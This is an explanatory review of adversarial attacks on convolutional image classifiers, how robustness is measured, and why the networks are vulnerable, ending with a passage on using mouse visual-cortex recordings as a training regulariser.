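# Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks, and whether brain-inspired regularisers or pixel similarities improve it

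## Adversarial perturbations, attacks and how robustness is measured

For almost any picture that an ordinarily trained convolutional network labels correctly, there is a nearby picture, often indistinguishable to a person, that it labels wrongly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but outputs "bus" after a slight, carefully chosen change to the pixels. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such changes. The standard way to get it, adversarial training, is slow and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, so several groups have looked to the brain for an alternative. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained networks whose internal responses had to resemble those of mouse visual cortex, and found them somewhat more robust.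 Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, got about the same benefit from similarities computed directly from pixels. The significance of these gains depends on the attacks used to test the networks and on the unit of measurement.

### What a convolutional network computes

The input to a network is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

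A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The layer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, usually setting negative totals to zero. It repeats this across the image with the same weights, so a filter that picks out vertical edges does so everywhere. The result is one map per filter, showing where its pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps and so responds to larger and more complicated patterns. The network turns the last maps into one score per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

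In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. It has a layer of 32 filters and then a layer of 64, each followed by a step that keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A final hidden layer has 1,024 units, each connected to every output of the previous step. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. After ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack.

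In most of the brain-inspired work, the networks are ResNets and the test images come from CIFAR-10. ResNets are deep networks with shortcut connections around groups of layers, and CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image x, chosen so that the network misclassifies x + δ. Two norms serve as the usual rulers for "small":

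$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of whichever norm is in use. An L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the most common setting for CIFAR-10, lets every value in the image go up or down by at most eight grey levels.

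Perturbation budgets in the L∞ and L2 norms are not directly comparable. A colour CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by eight grey levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images, which allows a shift of only about 2.3 grey levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

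Neither norm matches human perception well, and real attackers need not keep their changes small under either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a network that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

### Two measures of robustness

The minimal perturbation of an image is the smallest change, in a chosen norm, that makes the network misclassify it. Researchers report the median or mean over many images, and a larger value means a more robust network. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a fixed size ε. This equals the share of images whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε, counting the minimal perturbation as zero for images the network gets wrong before any attack. The two measures can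 still give very different impressions of a network's robustness.

Take five invented images and three invented networks, with the minimal L∞ perturbation of each image in grey levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 20% | 0% |
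| Network B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 80% | 0% |
| Network C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 40% | 40% |

Network B's median is twice network A's, but an attacker with the standard budget still fools it on every image. Network C has the lowest median but is the only network with any robust accuracy at 8/255.

A gap similar to the one between A and B occurs in practice. Li and colleagues report median minimal L∞ perturbations over 1,000 images of 0.0025 for a plain network and 0.0034 for one trained towards mouse cortex, a gain of more than a third. In grey levels, the median rises from about 0.64 to about 0.87, and both are less than the one-level step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. A median of 0.0034 also means that robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed one half. It is probably far lower, but the median alone is not enough to show that.

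Both measures are exact in principle, but nobody can search every possible perturbation, so researchers run an attack and record what it finds. If the attack finds a perturbation of a certain size, the true minimum is that size or smaller. If it fails on an image, another attack may still succeed. Every published figure from an attack is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

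### Attacks that use the gradient

A white-box attack uses the network's weights, and with them the gradient of the loss: for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

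$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the weights and y the correct class. FGSM takes little compute but is a weak attack, because it assumes that the loss rises linearly up to the edge of the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small signed step of size α, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, computes a fresh gradient at the new point and goes round again:

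$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π stands for the pulling back. The result depends on the step size and the number of steps, so a careful evaluation includes many values of both. Li and colleagues tried seven step sizes and between 10 and 200 steps.

Transfer attacks need no access to the target network. The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute network and applies it unchanged to the target, relying on the tendency of different networks to misclassify the same perturbed images. Attias and colleagues compute FGSM perturbations on an unregularised network and apply them to the regularised one. This is a weak test because the perturbations follow the substitute's gradient, so a change in training that only changes the direction of the target's gradient will look like robustness.

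A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand perturbations of 8/255, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. PGD perturbations transferred from an ordinarily trained copy lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network look almost immune. White-box attacks lowered its accuracy to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty.

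### Attacks that see only the output

Other black-box attacks query the target directly and use its outputs. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the final label. It starts from an image of random noise that the network assigns to a class other than the original picture's, and moves towards the original. At each step, it first moves in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it then takes a small step towards the original. It rejects any move that makes the label correct, and it adjusts both step lengths as it goes.

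The boundary attack is strong when run to convergence. On three ImageNet networks it found perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient methods, but on one of them, a ResNet-50, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image. If stopped early, it returns the perturbation it has reached so far, which can still be large. Attias and colleagues run it for 50 steps by default and for 10,000 in one analysis. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet images and should need fewer queries, and Brendel and colleagues note that the attack reaches nearly invisible perturbations long before it converges. Still, after 50 steps, a difference between two networks may reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each rather than how far away the decision boundary lies.

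SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), also needs the class probabilities. It uses a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, either single pixels or cosine waves of different spatial frequency. The attack picks a direction at random, adds a small amount of it to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and discards the direction if that also fails. After T steps of size ε, the L2 length of the total change is at most √T·ε, so a hundred steps of size 0.2 give at most 2.0. In the paper's test, the attack succeeded on half the ImageNet images within 944 queries using pixels and 582 using cosine waves.

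### AutoAttack

Any single attack can fail because of quirks in a particular network, so Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed package, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

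AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One network scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the other version. AutoAttack remains standard. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report that an adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 71.0% on clean ImageNet pictures, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

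Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues also call for an adaptive attack, designed to defeat the particular defence being tested. They argue that attacks with default settings were tuned against older defences and may not work properly on a new one.

### Gradient masking

Misfires of this kind often have one cause. A defence masks its gradients when it leaves attacks without a useful gradient to follow, although the damaging perturbations are still there. This can happen by accident. If a network's class scores grow very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD stands still. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions and can bring the attack back to life. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients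 Give a False Sense of Security*, describe other routes, among them operations that have no derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack has got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
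- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Any classifier should fall to zero when the attacker may replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

Athalye and colleagues warned that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of the signs on this list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to the practice, by then widespread, of treating the list as a sufficient test. The signs also appear only if an evaluation includes the right attacks. Attias and colleagues use only black-box attacks, on the ground that these are closer to real threats, so they have no white-box figure for comparison. The Boundary Attack does avoid the problem of masking, because it doesn't use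 gradients, provided that it runs long enough.

### Adversarial training, random noise and common corruptions

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding perturbations that give the current network a high loss. An ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. With seven PGD steps, every update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained only against FGSM resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The architecture that reached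 87.3% after adversarial training reaches 95.2% without it.

Tests with random noise are much easier for a network. They add Gaussian or uniform noise, or turn random pixels black or white ("salt and pepper"), and measure accuracy as the noise grows. Random changes do not tend to line up with the gradient, and their effects on the class scores mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little or no protection against FGSM. Their digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

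Common corruptions are distortions that cameras and weather produce, such as motion blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the first standard benchmark of them for ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart for small images, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. These benchmarks measure average performance over distortions that were not chosen to fool the network, so a network can score well and still have very little adversarial robustness. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

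## Why convolutional networks are vulnerable to imperceptible changes

Researchers have proposed several causes for this weakness since 2013. Some are properties of any classifier with a large input, and others are specific to convolution. They can all be partly right. Which causes are responsible matters for brain-inspired training, because a regulariser can only help if it changes whatever produces the weakness.

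### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network output l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

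$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\,l)$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" finds adversarial images by minimising a sum of two terms. The first keeps the change small, the second pulls the network towards the wrong class, and a search over the constant c finds a workable balance between them. The method succeeded on every image tried. It made AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels.

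The perturbations also caused errors in other networks. Those made for one small digit classifier, with an average distortion of 0.065, caused 20.3% errors in a second classifier with fewer units. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the second classifier, and a standard deviation of 0.3 caused 5%, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

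Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling rarely hits. Their own digit experiments fit that idea badly. A linear classifier has flat class boundaries and no room for pockets, yet the average distortion needed to fool it was 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

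### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is ordinary linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so a perturbation η changes its score by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then changes by

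$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight.

A colour CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If a linear classifier gives each input a weight of size 0.01, changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003. An attacker who chooses every sign so that these shifts add up can move the score by about 0.96. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. An attacker could therefore change the class of an image with a score of 0.5 by changing each input by about 4.2/255, while random signs at 8/255 would almost never change it.

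The ratio between the two shifts is √n regardless of the size of the weights, or about 55 in this case and about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. This is why a network can be barely affected by random noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave several pieces of evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. A logistic regression model, which computes a single weighted sum, misclassified 1.6% of clean images when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, a deep network's class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. Adversarial images therefore occupy broad regions, which also explains why perturbations transfer between models. On adversarial images that both a deep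 network and a simple softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging networks helped little, as an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

The linear account explains how small changes add up if a classifier spreads its weights thinly over thousands of inputs, but not why training produces such weights. Small changes would have much less effect on a classifier that relied on a few strong cues.

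### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that remains true after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

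$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class of unseen photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real data. They took a training image, say a dog, picked a different class such as cat, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output "cat". They then stored the image with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so to a person the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

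With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for training on the original images. In a harder version, the target depended on the true class, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example. The visible content then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that learned from it would have scored below chance. The new network still reached 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet, the random version gave 87.9% and the harder version 64.4%.

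The harder version is more convincing. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, a little information about the true class leaks through robust features, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy. In the harder version, any such leak would lower the accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, built a new image that produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer. They started each one from an unrelated picture, so that whatever the robust network ignored would carry no information about the class. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with substantial robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they used an ordinarily trained network to build the images, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness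 if the fragile patterns are missing from the data.

Not every adversarial example works through a predictive feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't: they fail to transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. A transfer attack is therefore likely to find fragile features that two networks share but miss bugs specific to the target.

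### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, approach the problem from errors that nobody chose. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier the boundary is a flat plane, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. That part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with the same σ, so the L2 distance d from the clean image to the plane is

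$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from it. A 1% error rate at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the linear prediction holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the linear prediction, whether the network was trained normally or with added noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The fit is looser for single images. For one picture of a panda, the predicted distance based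 on errors in noise was 0.246, but PGD aimed at the same wrong class found an error at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class at 0.024.

A second result, which follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat decision boundary makes this distance as large as possible. Any network that makes mistakes in noise must therefore have adversarial examples close to typical noisy images. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image itself, so the measurements are also needed.

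The formula explains most of the apparent conflict with the finding of Goodfellow and colleagues that training on random noise barely helped against FGSM. Their noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.25 on digits of 784 pixels. A linear classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of 0.25 has its boundary only 0.58 from the digit, and cutting the error rate to one in a billion would move the boundary to just 1.5. FGSM at a budget of 0.25 moves the digit by an L2 distance of 7, so noise training can work as intended and still leave the network open to the attack. Against smaller budgets, Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did.

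Noise training is also hard to do well. A network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise also do not always occur together. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations but made no fewer errors in noise.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled visual task and approximated training on unlimited data. The remaining test errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images difficult, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that the task itself could generate cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the errors that people would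 find inexcusable were therefore on images just outside the range that training covers.

### High spatial frequencies

Fine texture may be one pattern that predicts the class but that people overlook. Any image is a sum of waves, with low spatial frequencies carrying broad areas of light and dark and high ones carrying fine detail. Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that perturbations against ordinary convolutional networks consist mostly of high frequencies, while those against adversarially trained networks have lower frequencies. Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that convolutional networks use high-frequency detail that people can barely perceive, and need it for their best accuracy.

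Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that training a network on blurred images, so that it never learns to use fine detail, did not make it robust. They removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only the central 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequency grid. The resulting network classified 92.03% of clean images correctly, but only 0.05% under a 20-step PGD attack. An adversarially trained network of the same type scored 81.98% and 51.69%. The perturbations against the blur-trained network had shifted to the low frequencies it used.

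The adversarially trained network relied more on coarse structure. It classified 57.82% of heavily blurred test images correctly, compared with 17.93% for the ordinary network and 45.29% for the blur-trained one. So a preference for low frequencies accompanies robustness but is not enough to produce it. This distinction is important for interpreting the evidence on networks regularised with brain data, which other sections cover.

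The vulnerable frequencies also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found the high-frequency part of a perturbation more damaging than the low-frequency part, and on Tiny ImageNet they found the reverse. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, give a mathematical reason for such differences. A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, frequency by frequency. In the simplest linear case, weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the network's sensitivity to a frequency by the factor

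$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda/\tau}$$

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, so sensitivity should be highest there. When Godfrey and colleagues trained networks on images without low frequencies, sensitivity shifted towards the middle of the spectrum, largely as predicted. Some sensitivity to low frequencies remained, though, and the pattern could break down in ResNets.

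*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, by Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), suggests the same, though it did not test adversarial attacks. On images such as tissue slides and textiles, networks relied heavily on a few low frequencies, although finer detail predicted the class better. Removing those low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the networks used the spectrum more evenly, so findings about frequencies on CIFAR-10 may not apply to other kinds of image.

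Copying human vision is not a simple way to make networks robust either. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise in one frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to halve recognition. The band sensitive to noise was one octave wide (a doubling of frequency) in 14 people and 2.3 to almost 6 octaves wide in 76 networks. They suggest that narrower bands might make networks more robust, but among their adversarially trained networks the more robust ones had wider bands.

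### What convolution contributes

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the networks' weakness to high-frequency changes to the small filters in convolutional layers. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. A 3-by-3 filter therefore cannot respond only to coarse structure, and stacking such filters shifts more of the network's sensitivity to high frequencies.

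One study compared four types of layer on CIFAR-10: fully connected layers, convolutions with filters as wide as the image, ordinary convolutions with small filters, and locally connected layers, which also look at small patches but learn separate weights for each position. Perturbations against the networks with small convolutional filters had the most high-frequency content. Those against the locally connected networks had much less, so the bias toward high frequencies requires both small filters and reusing the same weights across the image.

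Another experiment hid a signal for each class in a chosen band of frequencies and tested which networks learned to use it. Linear networks with three hidden layers all reached 100% accuracy when the signal was in the low frequencies. When it was in the high frequencies, networks with small convolutional filters reached 98.47%, those with locally connected layers reached 54.73%, and the other two types reached about 41%, the same as without any signal. Convolution with small filters therefore makes fine detail unusually easy to learn. This appears to conflict with the theory of Godfrey and colleagues, which predicts that networks are most sensitive at low frequencies, but that theory assumes filters as wide as the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no such difference between the architectures on handwritten digits, which contain little useful fine detail.

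*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) examines another property of convolution, shift invariance. A shift-invariant network gives the same answer when an object moves across the picture. Suppose one class is a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other is the same image with a black dot instead. Grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1, and the image has d pixels. A linear classifier free to use the dot's position can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image.

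A shift-invariant linear classifier must treat every position alike, so it can use only the sum of the pixels, which is +1 for the white-dot image and −1 for the other. Subtracting 1/d from each of the d pixels of the white-dot image brings its sum to zero, which is on the decision boundary. This perturbation's L2 length is √d × 1/d = 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for a 32-by-32 image and shrinks as the image grows. Singla and colleagues proved a corresponding result for infinitely wide convolutional networks under certain assumptions, and the networks they trained followed the same curve.

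The best-controlled test on real images changes only the shift invariance. Singla and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, and varied how far the filters could slide past the edge. The network kept its prediction for 18% of randomly shifted images when the filters could not slide, and for 98% when they could slide the furthest. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to PGD attacks.

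Their comparisons between well-known architectures are weaker evidence, because the networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network lost accuracy more slowly under attack than ResNets on CIFAR-10, but they also had lower clean accuracy. The attack used only ten steps and one random start, so the robust accuracies are loose upper bounds.

Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. In an artificial task where the classes were made of waves of different frequencies, changing a convolutional network's prediction took an average perturbation of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected network. Shifting a wave produces only combinations of the same two waves, so invariance does not reduce robustness there. When the classes were made of random perpendicular vectors, the convolutional network was less robust, at 0.033 compared with 0.113 for the fully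 connected one.

Transformers help separate the effect of convolution from other possible causes of vulnerability. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them, so it has no sliding filters after its first layer. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that the perturbations against them had more energy in low frequencies than those against a ResNet-18. Removing weight sharing from the first layer shifted the energy to even lower frequencies. PGD still succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for all six transformers and the ResNet.

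Success rates this close to 100% can hide differences in how large a perturbation each network needs. Singla and colleagues varied the maximum perturbation size and found that two transformers lost accuracy more slowly than two ResNets with the same pretraining. The transformers were also somewhat less shift-invariant. Convolution therefore shapes the perturbations and may make smaller ones sufficient, but vulnerability does not require it, since linear classifiers and fully connected networks are also vulnerable.

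### What a useful regulariser would have to do

On the linear account, a regulariser has to reduce the total size of the input gradient relative to the gap between class scores. A blanket penalty on weights does this crudely because it doesn't target the right directions. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the first layer's weights, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error, while smaller values allowed training but brought no benefit.

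According to the feature-based account, convolutional networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the class but reverse under small changes. If visual cortex ignores these patterns, its responses could be a suitable training target, and some loss of clean accuracy would be a normal side effect. A simple model that Ilyas and colleagues solved mathematically suggests why pixel similarity might also work. In the model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds of points. Ordinary training measures distance relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker is limited by L2 length. Adversarial training blends the two measures, with more weight on L2 length as the attacker's budget grows. A regulariser that matches a network's similarities to pixel similarities pushes in roughly the same direction, although the model does not guarantee a large effect in a deep network.

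If the link with noise errors holds, a regulariser that moves the decision boundary away from the inputs should also reduce errors in Gaussian noise, which is easy to test. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve performance in noise. Better performance in noise is weaker evidence of adversarial robustness, since a large improvement may correspond to a small increase in distance to the boundary.

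A regulariser that only trains a network to ignore fine, high-frequency detail could do well in tests with perturbations transferred from an ordinary network, because many of those consist of such detail. A white-box attack on the regularised network would search for low-frequency perturbations instead. The network will be robust only if the regulariser lowers its sensitivity to the frequencies it still uses.

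A regulariser doesn't change a convolutional network's sliding filters, so it has to counteract any bias they introduce. Two pictures of the same object in different positions can have very different pixels, so a regulariser that targets pixel similarity discourages shift invariance. If Singla and colleagues are right that shift invariance can reduce robustness, this could explain part of any gain from such a regulariser.

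## Recordings from mouse visual cortex as a training target

A perturbation that changes a network's answer usually leaves a person's answer unchanged, so the original and perturbed pictures probably cause similar activity in the visual system. Li and colleagues therefore reasoned that a network trained to match the brain's similarities between pictures should be harder to fool. They did not record responses to adversarial images, so they had to assume that the activity is similar, an assumption a later section examines. They tested whether similarities from mouse V1 make a better training target than shuffled similarities or those of another network.

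### The recordings

Awake mice viewed greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each, with their heads held still but free to run on a treadmill. A two-photon microscope, which detects neural activity as changes in fluorescence, recorded about 8,000 units (what the analysis treats as single cells) at once in V1. Each recording session, or scan, used 5,100 photographs shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels. The mice saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times, for a total of 6,000 presentations.

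Li and colleagues combined eight scans, probably from three animals, since the scan labels begin with only three different numbers. The scans contained more than 40,000 units in total, according to *Additional analysis and results*, the appendix to a later paper by the same group.

Mice were a practical choice because genetic tools make it possible to record thousands of their neurons at once. A conference reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues objected that mice are "pretty much blind". In the published version, Li and colleagues concede that mouse vision is less sophisticated than primate vision, but say it is still one of the animal's major senses. The photographs were grey because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to human vision.

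### From noisy responses to similarities

A neuron in an awake animal responds differently each time it sees the same picture. The 100 repeated photographs made it possible to measure this variability. For each neuron *a*, Li and colleagues computed a weight

$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's average response from picture to picture, and η measures how much its responses to the same picture vary between repeats. Suppose that one neuron has σ = 2 and η = 1, and another has σ = 0.5 and η = 2.5. Their weights are 2 and 0.2, so the second neuron's responses count for a tenth as much as the first's.

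After this scaling, the responses to one picture form a vector with one number per neuron. Li and colleagues subtracted the mean vector over all pictures and rescaled the result to unit length. The representational similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their rescaled vectors. It is 1 if the two pictures raise and lower the same neurons' responses in the same proportions, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

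Similarities make it possible to compare a network layer with a brain area without matching units to neurons. The main alternative, which other researchers later used with monkey data, is to train the network to predict the recorded responses through an extra linear layer. Li and colleagues argued that this constrains the network less, because the linear layer can undo many distortions in the network's representation.

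Showing each photograph once gives a poor estimate of how similar the neural responses to two photographs are. Li and colleagues showed 100 of their 5,100 photographs ten times each. For each pair of these, they averaged the similarity over all 100 ways of pairing a response to one with a response to the other. Similarities from single trials had a correlation of only 0.39 with these averages, which is a problem because the other 5,000 photographs were shown only once.

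The averaged similarities were stable across scans, varying much less than single-trial similarities did between repeats. Averaging over many pairs of trials explains part of that difference, but the clusters of similar pictures were also visible in every scan.

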